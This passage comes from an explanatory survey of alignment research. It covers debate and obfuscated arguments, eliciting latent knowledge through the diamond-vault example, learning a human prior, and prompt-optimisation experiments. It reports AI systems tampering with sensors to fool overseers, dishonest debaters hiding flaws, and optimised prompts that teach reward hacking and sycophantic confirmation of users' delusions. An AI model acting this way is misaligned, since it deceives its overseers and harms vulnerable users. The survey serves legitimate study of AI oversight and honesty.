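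Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater points to a quick test that shows the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which, at every further split, could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere in this argument, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the quick test.

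Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would defeat debate, because a judge might see that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They were more troubled by their experiments, in which people who knew physics debated physics problems before judges who knew little. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater supports the answer with a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on.

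Honest arguments did not reliably look different from dishonest ones. Two honest argument trees each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

Checking steps at random does not help much when an argument has only one flaw. If one step in 10,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. If 2,000 are false, a judge who checks ten has about an 89% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

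*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why long arguments are hard to avoid. A model's computation may be quite short even when the argument a person could judge step by step is too long to write out. The debaters therefore have to use the short computation as a guide to the long argument, and obfuscation occurs when the computation does not show which branch of the argument is wrong.

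Barnes and Christiano saw imitative generalisation as a possible way round the problem of flaws going unnoticed in long arguments, because people who trust z do not need an argument from first principles for every rule of thumb. But if z is too large to read, people need debate or amplification to consult it, and a flaw can also go unnoticed in a long argument about what z implies.

### Making the prover find the error

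Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each one but does not have to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. In the next round she breaks that claim down, and Bob gives probabilities for the pieces. Alice earns a reward if his new figures contradict his old one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's figures. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes an error recovers whatever she lost earlier.

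Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten claims. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false, which still implies that the whole argument fails. Alice probably picks a true claim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she again hides one flaw among ten claims, he will be off by about one point in the next round. Her rewards are small because she cannot find a large error in his estimates.

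The guarantee for honest arguments assumes that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. By contrast, a proof in which every step must hold becomes less stable with each added step.

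With d levels of argument, an honest Alice who has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. If a dishonest Alice answers only a fraction p of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can hold her average to p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error. This limit applies even when her argument is unstable, so a lack of stability may lead the protocol to reject true claims but not to reward false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem in a July 2026 revision, after three new co-authors found an error in the original definition of stability. Two practical limits remain. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The protocol therefore suits arguments with few branches, but the drug example is stable because it draws on many studies. The proof also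 constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that nobody can run, since each step needs access to the truth. It shows that a good strategy exists, but Bob would have to learn it through training.

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. A judge could always avoid being misled if it ignored every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original problem was how a judge could accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and honest arguments that are large and fragile still fail.

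A later result suggests that this limit is hard to escape. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob either shows that Alice's argument depends too delicately on its parts, in which case she loses, or picks one part at random. The odds of picking each part are calculated from the structure of the argument, and Bob gives no probabilities himself. If Alice is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part each time, and at least a 1/ρ^d chance of doing so at every one of d levels. With 99 papers at each of three levels and ρ = 4, that means on the order of 64 debates, whereas an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

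Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that uses people only to answer questions needs a number of human judgements that grows as ρ^d. If every one of 99 claims must be true, ρ is 99, and debate needs as many judgements as checking them all. This agrees with Barnes and Christiano's conclusion from their experiments. Debate may work for a forecast that rests on thousands of independent repair logs, but it will not work for a long engineering calculation that fails if any one step is wrong.

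Training has also proved harder than the theory implies. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that language models trained to play the prover-estimator game settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Other forms of debate have done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on problems in code, logic and mathematics, a weaker model judged stronger ones better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, but only if the judge was already above a certain level of ability. This result is encouraging for ordinary disputes about what z implies, but it does not show that a judge could detect an obfuscated argument.

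### Judging thousands of claims at once

Even if debate let people use a huge z, the search would still need their prior for it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes this as the harder task. To label one dog, a person needs only the entries on similar dogs, but the prior depends on all of z. One objection to Barnes's proposal was that nobody knows, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a conjunction of many large claims.

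The low probability of a long manual is a minor problem, because the search compares manuals. A thousand independent statements, each 99% likely, are all true with a probability of only about 0.00004, but adding one such statement lowers the log prior by just 0.01. The statement is worth adding if it improves the fit by more than that. This is why Barnes's proposal to ask people only for comparisons is appealing.

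The comparison raises the same difficulty again. When someone adds a statement s to z, the log prior changes by log P(s | z), the log probability of s given everything already in z. A person can judge s alone if the rest of z has no bearing on it. Irving gives an example, from the economist Tyler Cowen, where it does. On Cowen's account, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. An entry recommending stimulus and another, thousands of pages away, recommending a higher minimum wage could each look reasonable to the person who approved it.

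Evan Hubinger suggested letting a debater point out that the same model would have given a conflicting answer to a different question. He conceded that this fails if the inconsistency is spread over too many statements to show to a person. Irving describes such a case, in which a long ring of statements each differ slightly from the next. A debate covers only a short stretch of the ring, so a dishonest model can give high probabilities to the statements in whichever stretch is being debated, even if the statements around the whole ring cannot all be that probable. A working method would have to sample statements from all around the ring and lower their probabilities where these were jointly too high.

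Small errors also add up. If people overrate each of 10,000 changes by 0.01 points, the total error is 100 points, five times the gap between the two husky rules. Independent errors of that size would mostly cancel, leaving about one point. Comparisons are therefore much more reliable when people make careless mistakes than when they share a bias or when a search favours the changes they overrate.

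A text that Mz generates from a code can also contradict itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes an experiment in which a language model moved gradually between two sentences and produced "i can't do it" followed immediately by "i can do it". If z counts as true only when every statement Mz can produce is true, one such pair gives z a prior of zero. Attaching a probability to each statement would avoid this, but people would then have to judge whether all the probabilities are consistent with one another.

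Irving thought an approximate method could resist exploitation by even a very clever model. Some numerical calculations have guaranteed limits on their rounding errors, so no model, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds them. A similar guarantee could support the safety margin he hoped for, though nobody has yet worked out how large that margin would need to be. In a comment on the *Notes*, he added that the alternative would be to restrict a model to acting only on knowledge that people can interpret.

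## What happens when the model's concepts do not match human ones?

The search might find a z that people can read and judge, and that predicts the data as well as any network could. People may still be unable to use it, because it may describe the world without any of the concepts in their questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, found this problem by taking a series of proposals, including imitative generalisation, and looking for a counterexample to each one.

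### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault has a camera and many moving parts that people don't know how to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI uses a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI tries many sequences in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted video people would like best.

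Some action sequences end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. Their predicted videos look perfect, so the search may choose one of these sequences. The predictor could hardly have forecast such a video without representing the tampering in some way. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

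"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favours questioning the predictor through a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough to label with confidence. This training could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator, as the opening section described.

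To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram that shows which variables influence which others, and with what probability. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point, but none for the diamond's location. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and gives the person's term for the place where it finds it. The human simulator uses only the predicted video to work out what a person who watched it would believe.

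Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the model, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still usually work.

### Better-informed labels

The two reporters give the same answers on easy cases, so developers need harder cases with correct labels. They can get some by having a person operate the vault and try to fool colleagues, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

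However, a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The next proposal is to use AI assistants to extend what people know. The assistants could help people run experiments, test hypotheses and follow arguments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". Christiano and colleagues assume that amplification or debate makes the assistants honest. People could then stage and label attacks they would not have understood before.

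The counterexample to this is that acquiring knowledge in a form people can understand may take more effort. Training acquires knowledge by adjusting weights through gradient descent, whereas science proceeds by steps that people understand, and there is no particular reason why the two should take the same effort to reach the same knowledge. For example, a future version of AlphaFold might take much less compute to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

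This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a competitive method, meaning one that uses only slightly more computation than ordinary training. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train, the whole method may use 110, and people doing science would need 1,000 to learn everything the predictor has learned. People would then remain ignorant of much of it. A reporter that imitated the best-informed people possible within that limit would pass every test they set but miss attacks beyond their understanding. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might yet show that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

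Christiano and colleagues offer imitative generalisation as an answer to the problem that science may need more compute than gradient descent. People adopt hypotheses found by a search instead of discovering them through science. In the vault example, z is the best-scoring change to people's own Bayes net. If the search can match gradient descent on the same compute budget, people will come to understand the transistor attack and can label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has overcome the technical difficulties, which would include the size of z and the search for it.

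### A correct description without diamonds

People hope that the search will add to their picture of the world, for instance by improving their account of transistors, while "diamond" and "robber" keep their usual meanings. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best includes no concept of a diamond or a robber. This problem is called ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of basic things and categories someone uses to describe the world.

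For example, z might describe the vault by giving the position and velocity of every atom and the rules for how atoms move. Given enough computing power, a person with this z could predict every pixel of the next video. But z has no entry that answers "Is the diamond still there?" The person would first have to work out which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond. That might be manageable, since diamond has a regular crystal structure, but identifying the arrangements that count as a robber, or as someone tampering with a camera, would be far harder.

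The human prior ruled out the white-pixel rule for huskies because the rule was absurd. It would not rule out the atomic description, which may be true and which a person who knows physics would find plausible. Fit to the data would not rule it out either, because the data are videos and z predicts them very well. The search could also keep the word "diamond" but attach it to something else, such as whatever makes the camera record a sparkle. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would be even worse if nobody noticed.

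Christiano and colleagues find mismatches in physics useful as examples but unlikely in practice. A mismatch can also arise because an AI's concepts are broader than ours. For example, an AI might forecast the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about mismatches that have no simple description. In the language models of 2021, they saw some structures that people could recognise and many that people could not. They thought these models might share most human concepts, but also that some of the models' computation might have no short explanation.

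People with such a z are still better off than people without one, because they can run it and study how it makes its predictions. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe hand us the program, along with a viewer that shows us walking around and talking. Matching the program's parts to familiar things might take only a few years, compared with the tens of thousands it might have taken to work out the program from scratch, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it.

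But they could not describe a procedure that would let people recognise the right match for whatever z they receive. If developers search for a match by checking whether its answers look right to people, they may get the human simulator again. They would then still have a model that predicts well and no reliable way to question it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right match "ontology identification".

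### Which gaps in understanding matter?

Earlier in 2021, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano had asked whether even a perfect translation would be good enough. Such a translation maps each state of the world, as the AI represents it, to the corresponding state in the human picture, and it has to leave things out. If the AI represents bacteria and people have never heard of them, the translation includes Alice's illness but omits the bacteria. In a more worrying case, the AI's plan fills the world with tiny machines that could easily overpower people, but the translation still shows people in control.

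Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem, but tentatively concluded that it is not a fundamental one. Things that people cannot understand harm them only through consequences they can understand. Suppose machines slightly bias seemingly random events in people's brains, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. People can see that these events all favour paperclips, and object, without understanding the machines. They can also put off learning about the machines, as long as the AI keeps them safe, lets them think things through in their own way, and leaves their options open.

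One objection is that the harm might take decades to appear. Christiano replies that an AI that causes such harm, or can prevent it, must be reasoning about the long-term effects somewhere. People need access to that reasoning, not to the concept of a tiny machine. This makes the mismatch less important, but people still need an honest account of the reasoning, and he treats getting one as a separate problem.

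*Eliciting latent knowledge* sets the same limit on its goal, which is to get correct answers only to questions that already make sense to people and have clear answers. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and ask whether there was miasma at a party after which ten guests fell ill. An AI that knows about viruses can reasonably say yes, because people use "miasma" to mean whatever makes guests at the same party ill together. If a poisoner had targeted the guests one by one, it should say no. Christiano and colleagues would not use this question as a test because the concept of miasma is too vague, unlike the question of whether a thief has taken the diamond.

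The harder problem, in Christiano's view, is that the observations themselves may mislead. An AI could answer a question by either of two routes:

intended: AI's state of the world → c → human state of the world → answer

indirect: AI's state of the world → predicted observations → what a person would infer → answer

Suppose a cat is in the room in one state, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The intended route leads to "there is a cat" for the real cat and "someone has hacked the camera" for the fake one. The indirect route leads to "there is a cat" for both.

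A mismatch may make honest answers hard to produce, and it may also make training more likely to favour the indirect route, which gives misleading ones. The intended route needs c, which may be very complicated if the AI's concepts are far from human ones. The indirect route needs only the human picture of the world and an account of what people would observe in each state, so it may be simpler to learn.

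In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano had already proposed a way to favour honest answers. The machinery for honest answers takes up space in the model, but it could make up for this by helping the model represent people more briefly. If people are right about easy questions, a model that can work out the right answers can already predict much of what people will say. When the model's concepts do not match human ones, the space saved may be less than the space c takes up. Christiano was not confident in the argument, and thought c might be simple.

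### Can training favour the translator?

If both reporters give the same answers in training, developers could still try to penalise some feature of the human simulator's internal workings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes several such penalties.

A complexity penalty favours the human simulator over the translator if the predictor is large enough. The penalty is appealing because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to state how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the translator may grow with the predictor. For example, if people think in terms of solid objects and the predictor represents the world as fields, the translator has to relate fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and so on up to a person.

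A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. It is meant to favour the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason through the human picture for every question. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, reading off the relevant ones may take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the others. They did not rule out that training questions could be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

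Another idea uses the order of the predictor's calculations, which may determine what happens to the diamond well before they determine what the final video shows. An honest reporter could answer at that point, while the human simulator would have to wait for the video, so developers could penalise reporters that rely on late calculations. The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is already clear that no person will ever believe the diamond is missing, but not whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can therefore answer "it is safe" before an honest one can answer.

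People could also compare answers across cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical, but one uses an obvious trick and the other a hidden one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably imitating people. Christiano had suggested something similar for the hacked camera. The state in which the hack is perfect lies close to states in which the picture flickers and reveals the hack, so a good map should describe them all similarly. But he could not find a way to define "close" in the AI's own terms. A bad reporter might also learn to give consistent answers, though this could take more computation than answering truthfully.

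None of these penalties proved to be a complete solution, but Christiano and colleagues did not consider the problem hopeless. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. If the group had to deploy a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

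The 2026 impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out this line of work, because it applies to training that favours no model over another that performs equally well, and a penalty on internal workings distinguishes between such models. The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers share the same set of variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. So feedback alone cannot guarantee honesty even when everyone's concepts match. With a mismatch, the goal itself is unclear. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

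### Knowledge spread over many statements

People can also fail to take in what a model knows even when every word of it is familiar. *Learning the smooth prior*, which Evan Hubinger published in 2022 from notes Geoffrey Irving wrote in January 2021, addresses this problem. Some knowledge is statistical: it consists of how a great many statements vary together, and people can consider only a few statements at a time.

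"Smooth" means that a network that generates statements can move from one to another in small steps. *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that there is probably no natural boundary at which to cut z into independent blocks. People also can't assume that each statement depends on only a few neighbours, because the network can always produce more statements that are nearly the same.

Irving hoped a weaker assumption might be enough. His "n-way assumption" is that the probability of z as a whole can be computed from the probabilities of groups of n statements. This assumption can fail when n is 2, as with the four-sided die in an earlier section, and similar examples exist for every n.

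Suppose there are ten coins and ten statements, "coin 1 is heads", "coin 2 is heads" and so on. The coins are random, except that the number of heads is always even in one world and always odd in another. The probability that any given nine statements are all true is 1/512 in both worlds. The probability that all ten are true is 1/512 in the even world and zero in the odd one. Somebody who judged every group of nine statements perfectly would still not know which world they were in.

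Real patterns are rarely this awkward. Rohin Shah suggested that n could increase as models become more capable, to keep the chance that a model finds a misleading argument very low. Irving preferred to rely on a safety margin.

In a comment on the *Notes*, Irving extended the worry to interpretability. Even if tools could show what a model is thinking, some of the content would be statistical, and he did not see how people could take it in without some simplifying assumption. He saw two conditions under which a system might still be safe:

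- **The simplified account is close enough.** The gap between what people can work out under the n-way assumption and what the model picks up is smaller than the available safety margin. If engineers build a levee to withstand twice the expected load, for example, they can tolerate an account that misses interactions worth 20% of the load, but not one that misses interactions that would triple it.
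- **The model acts only on what people can interpret.** This requires something like a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, along with a way to stop the model using anything else it knows. The model could then recommend a levee only on grounds that the engineers can follow. It would presumably perform worse than an unrestricted model wherever its advantage lies in patterns that nobody can explain.

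Neither condition has an established test. To check the first, people would need to measure what their simplified account leaves out, which they cannot see directly.

### Reading a network that has no word for it

Ontology mismatch affects microscope AI too. In a passage that *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes, Barnes observed that microscope AI requires everything a network knows to be put in a form people can understand, much as imitative generalisation does. If the concepts that predict best have no human counterpart, both methods will have difficulty.

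In the easiest case, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, and people can read it directly. They would still have to check that the neuron does not instead represent whether a person would think the diamond is there, perhaps by looking at how it relates to other neurons. In the hard case, "diamond" corresponds to a complicated function of thousands of activations. An interpreter who is free to combine activations in any way can find a function that matches every labelled example, even if the network uses no such concept. Christiano and colleagues warn that the worst cases are those where the translation is more complex than the predictor, because it is then easy to invent the structure people are looking for.

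They therefore see interpretability and training a reporter as closely related. Both need rules for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, and good rules for one could work for the other.

Christiano's reassurance about the tiny machines also helps microscope AI less. Engineers deciding what to do about a levee may need only a truthful "yes, it will fail", which a direct translator can give without explaining any unfamiliar concept. Someone who studies a network to learn about the world wants the explanation, and the concepts that people lack may be its most valuable part.

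Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks use such concepts. The *Inside-Out* experiments suggest that at least some unreported knowledge can be read in familiar terms, but they could not detect a concept that people don't have. Chess allows a more direct test, because a superhuman program may use principles that human players have never put into words, and strong players can try to learn them.

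## Has machine learning that stores its lessons in readable text been made to work?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full test of imitative generalisation. Such a test would need a search that fits a readable z to data, people who judge how plausible z is, and people who use z to answer questions unlike those in the data. Several recent experiments have some of these parts. Most come from prompt optimisation, in which a search changes a language model's written instructions but not its weights, so whatever is learned has to be stored in the text.

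Biddulph and Carroll (2026) report the most relevant experiment for safety in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They gave the search a flawed grader so that it would learn a bad habit, then checked whether the resulting text described the habit in plain words.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll used a method called GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which involves two language models. One, the executor, does the task, following a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. The other, the optimiser, rewrites that prompt.

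1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds a single seed prompt. The executor uses it on ten training tasks.
2. The optimiser receives the prompt, the tasks, the executor's responses and the reward for each response. It considers which instructions helped and writes a new version.
3. The executor repeats the same ten tasks with the new prompt. If the average reward rises, GEPA tries the prompt on 50 validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
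4. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, which here was 1,000 scored responses. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average reward on the validation tasks.

GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from all those that have the top score on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many. It can therefore choose a prompt with a mediocre average that does best on one unusual task, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on an early success.

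GEPA uses reward in place of fit to the data. It has no counterpart to the human prior, so it does not penalise an absurd instruction that raises the reward.

### Three graders with a flaw

Each of the three tasks had a grader that rewarded something its designers did not want. When a model exploits a flaw like this, researchers call it reward hacking.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example in a block of metadata, and the grader rewards the hinted answer.
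- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask whether a delusional idea is true, such as whether the new streetlights are watching them. The grader rewards sensible replies to users who are sceptical of AI, but rewards agreement with users who trust it uncritically.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words, such as DEEP and NOWHERE, through common phrases, and then to list reasons why its links might be invalid. The grader reads this list, so a model that admits no faults scores higher.

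The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and three leading models of the time took turns as optimiser. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained the executor by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded responses more likely. They then read the reasoning the trained model wrote before each answer.

The prompts that often caused hacking usually described the hack. One sycophancy prompt divided users into sceptics and believers by whether they checked advice with professionals, and gave instructions to debunk the sceptics' suspicions and confirm the believers'. In Word Chain, a language model judge found the hack stated in 93% of the prompts that caused hacking more than 60% of the time, compared with 1% for the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning.

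The 93% comes from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimiser to look for exploits. Without that request, the figure was 32%, though only one such run learned to hack that often. They added the request because the optimisers seemed reluctant to suggest hacking, probably as a result of their safety training. In imitative generalisation, a model that proposes text may likewise leave out some of what can be learned from the data, and people who read the finished z could not tell that anything was missing.

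The comparison also favours prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, and they expect no particular advantage for prompts when an exploit requires such reasoning. The judge had a description of the exploit it was looking for, which someone reading an optimised prompt to find out what is wrong with a grader would not have.

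Text also leaves out whatever its reader already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticised its own work under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not have to discourage criticism. The same could happen with a manual for people. If engineers' misconceptions have distorted the labels in D, a z that fits those labels might not contain the misconceptions, because the engineers would supply them as they read. The engineers would then have no suspicious sentence to reject.

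### Deleting the bad lines

Another advantage of readable text is that people can edit it. Biddulph and Carroll had another language model remove the instructions that caused hacking and keep the rest. In all three tasks, the reward from the flawed grader fell, hacking became less common, and a second score, which measured what the designers actually wanted, rose. In Word Chain, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the second score rose from 0.39 to 0.49 out of 1.

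The editing model had been told which exploit to remove. When given only a general definition of reward hacking, it did about as well on the other two tasks but barely reduced hacking in Word Chain, where the rate stayed at 43%. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had not been told that every user would ask for a critique. A person judging a manual's plausibility could make the same mistake if they have not seen the questions it will help to answer.

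Deleting text after the search is a crude substitute for a prior. Imitative generalisation takes plausibility into account during the search, so the search can look for the best text that people would accept. If people edit only at the end, they get what remains of a text that the search built around an exploit. Some of the edited prompts still encouraged hacking indirectly. One described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the executor then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such lines look odd.

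Shorter prompts are easier to read carefully. A separate search that removed pieces of a prompt could cut its length by more than half while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shortened prompts described the exploit as often as the originals did.

### What stayed in the weights

Reinforcement learning reached a higher reward than any prompt in two of the three tasks. It also used between 20 and 160 times as many executor responses, so the comparison does not show what prompts could achieve with the same number. The gap still matters because imitative generalisation has to compete with ordinary training, and if the text leaves out some of what a network learns, developers will be tempted to use the network instead.

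To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll showed the optimiser the answers that a model trained by reinforcement learning had given on the same tasks, along with the rewards it received. This raised the final reward in Word Chain by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect in the other two tasks was not statistically significant, and the tests for Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain had only nine runs per condition. Adding the trained model's written reasoning brought no significant benefit, and may have done harm in Word Chain. These results are fairly encouraging, because they suggest the optimiser can put some of what a network has learned into words from its answers alone.

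But these lessons described what a grader rewards, and a leading language model could work them out from ten examples at a time. They were not facts about the world that only a network trained on a huge data set had learned.

### Putting a prior into the search

*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses almost the same objective as imitative generalisation. It also adds a prior to a fit term, with a prompt in place of z, but both terms come from a language model. The prior measures how natural the prompt is as text, and the fit term measures how likely the model is to answer correctly given that prompt.

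Zhou and Ou also have a partial answer to the problem that text has no gradient. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers before processing it, and the gradient for those numbers suggests which replacements might improve the score. The search tries one replacement at a time and is more likely to keep it if the score rises. Several copies of the search run in parallel, and some accept worse text more readily so that they can escape dead ends. In one test, the search had to find the second-to-last line of a famous Chinese poem, starting from the poem's first line. A single search stayed stuck on the first line, while nine linked searches found the right one.

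On 24 small language tasks, with six examples each, the method started from prompts written by an earlier system and raised average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.2%. Some individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. Accuracy at finding the second letter of a word rose from 10% to 63%. On a task called Membership, it fell from 81% to 49%, even though the new prompt scored far better on the six examples. That prompt included a length limit that probably suited those examples and failed on others. Like the husky rule about white pixels, it fitted the data because nothing in the data contradicted it.

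*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without a prior. It searched for questions that would make a small language model produce a given answer, such as "Roger Federer". A standard method that scored questions only on fit returned strings of code fragments and scraps of several languages. Many of these strings made the answer more probable than the original question did. With a prior for natural text and the paper's own search method, the questions were mostly readable but fit slightly worse. A language model compared the results of four methods and chose the paper's as the most plausible for 329 of 371 answers.

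That result overstates their method's advantage, because their method started from a fluent question while the other three started from random strings. One of the others had the same prior in its score and still produced gibberish, but when it also started from a fluent question, it nearly matched their method. So including the prior in the score was not enough to make the text readable, and the search also had to start near readable text.

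Readable questions were not always informative, either. When the answer was the racing driver Sebastian Vettel, the method produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". A reader can learn from this that the model connects Vettel with motor racing, but little else about him.

Both methods end with a single text, which is a drawback when two explanations are almost equally probable. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes a way to keep several explanations. A language model reads a description of a problem and writes many statistical models as code. Standard software fits each one to the data, and the final answer is an average that gives more weight to the models under which the data were more probable. Engineers who used this method could keep both the clay and the burrowing-animal explanations for levee failures. But the language model's proposals act as the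 prior, so an explanation that it never writes gets no weight.

### A lesson that nobody can see in the data

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover, as readable text, an instruction that people can't see in the data it influenced. The data come from a language model that is instructed to love cats and generates thousands of lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists may start to prefer cats too, although the numbers appear to have nothing to do with animals.

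Their method, SALVE, first replaces the system prompt with 128 lists of adjustable numbers and fits them to the data using gradients. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answers are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 64 possible next sentences, tests how well each resulting text predicts the data, and keeps the best four. This resembles Christiano's use of a latent code, a short list of numbers that stands for a text, except that SALVE ends with a text people can read in full.

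Across 20 runs covering four animals, the text named the right animal 18 times. Hu and colleagues then used the recovered texts as system prompts and asked the model about its favourite animal. It named the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original instruction and 4% with no prompt. The text therefore carried a lesson from D, continuing lists of numbers, to a very different D′, answering questions about a favourite animal.

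Seven other methods, run 20 times each, never named the animal. One of them, OPRO, has a language model propose prompts after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, much as GEPA's optimiser does, and it wrote generic advice about number puzzles. An optimiser that learns by reading the data can only write down what it detects, and a model reading repair logs might miss the levee pattern, as the engineers did. SALVE found the lesson because gradients had picked it up before any attempt to put it into words.

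Two features of the task helped. The hidden lesson was a short text, and SALVE searched with the same model that had generated the numbers. Hu and colleagues prove that in these conditions, with unlimited data and no filtering, no other prompt fits better than the original. There is no such guarantee for decades of river records. But SALVE also recovered traits from real data on people's preferences, after a selection procedure had picked out examples that favoured sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, and this worked across different models.

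The table compares these experiments with the parts of imitative generalisation.

| Experiment | Readable text | Fit to data | Prior | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biddulph and Carroll | Yes | Reward from a flawed grader | None; deletion afterwards | Same kind as in training |
| Zhou and Ou | Mostly | Six examples per task | Natural text, judged by a model | Same kind as in training |
| Nando Tezoh and colleagues | Mostly | One answer per search | Natural text, judged by a model | None |
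| *Large Language Bayes* | Yes, as code | Probability of the data | What a model tends to propose | Estimates from the fitted models |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | 10,000 lists of numbers | None in the score; a model words the text | Very different from the data |

None of them uses a human prior, and in none of them do people answer the new questions.

### Text that works for the wrong reason

All of this is useful only if text that works also means what it appears to mean, and often it does not. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that machine-optimised prompts can steer a model reliably even when they consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns.

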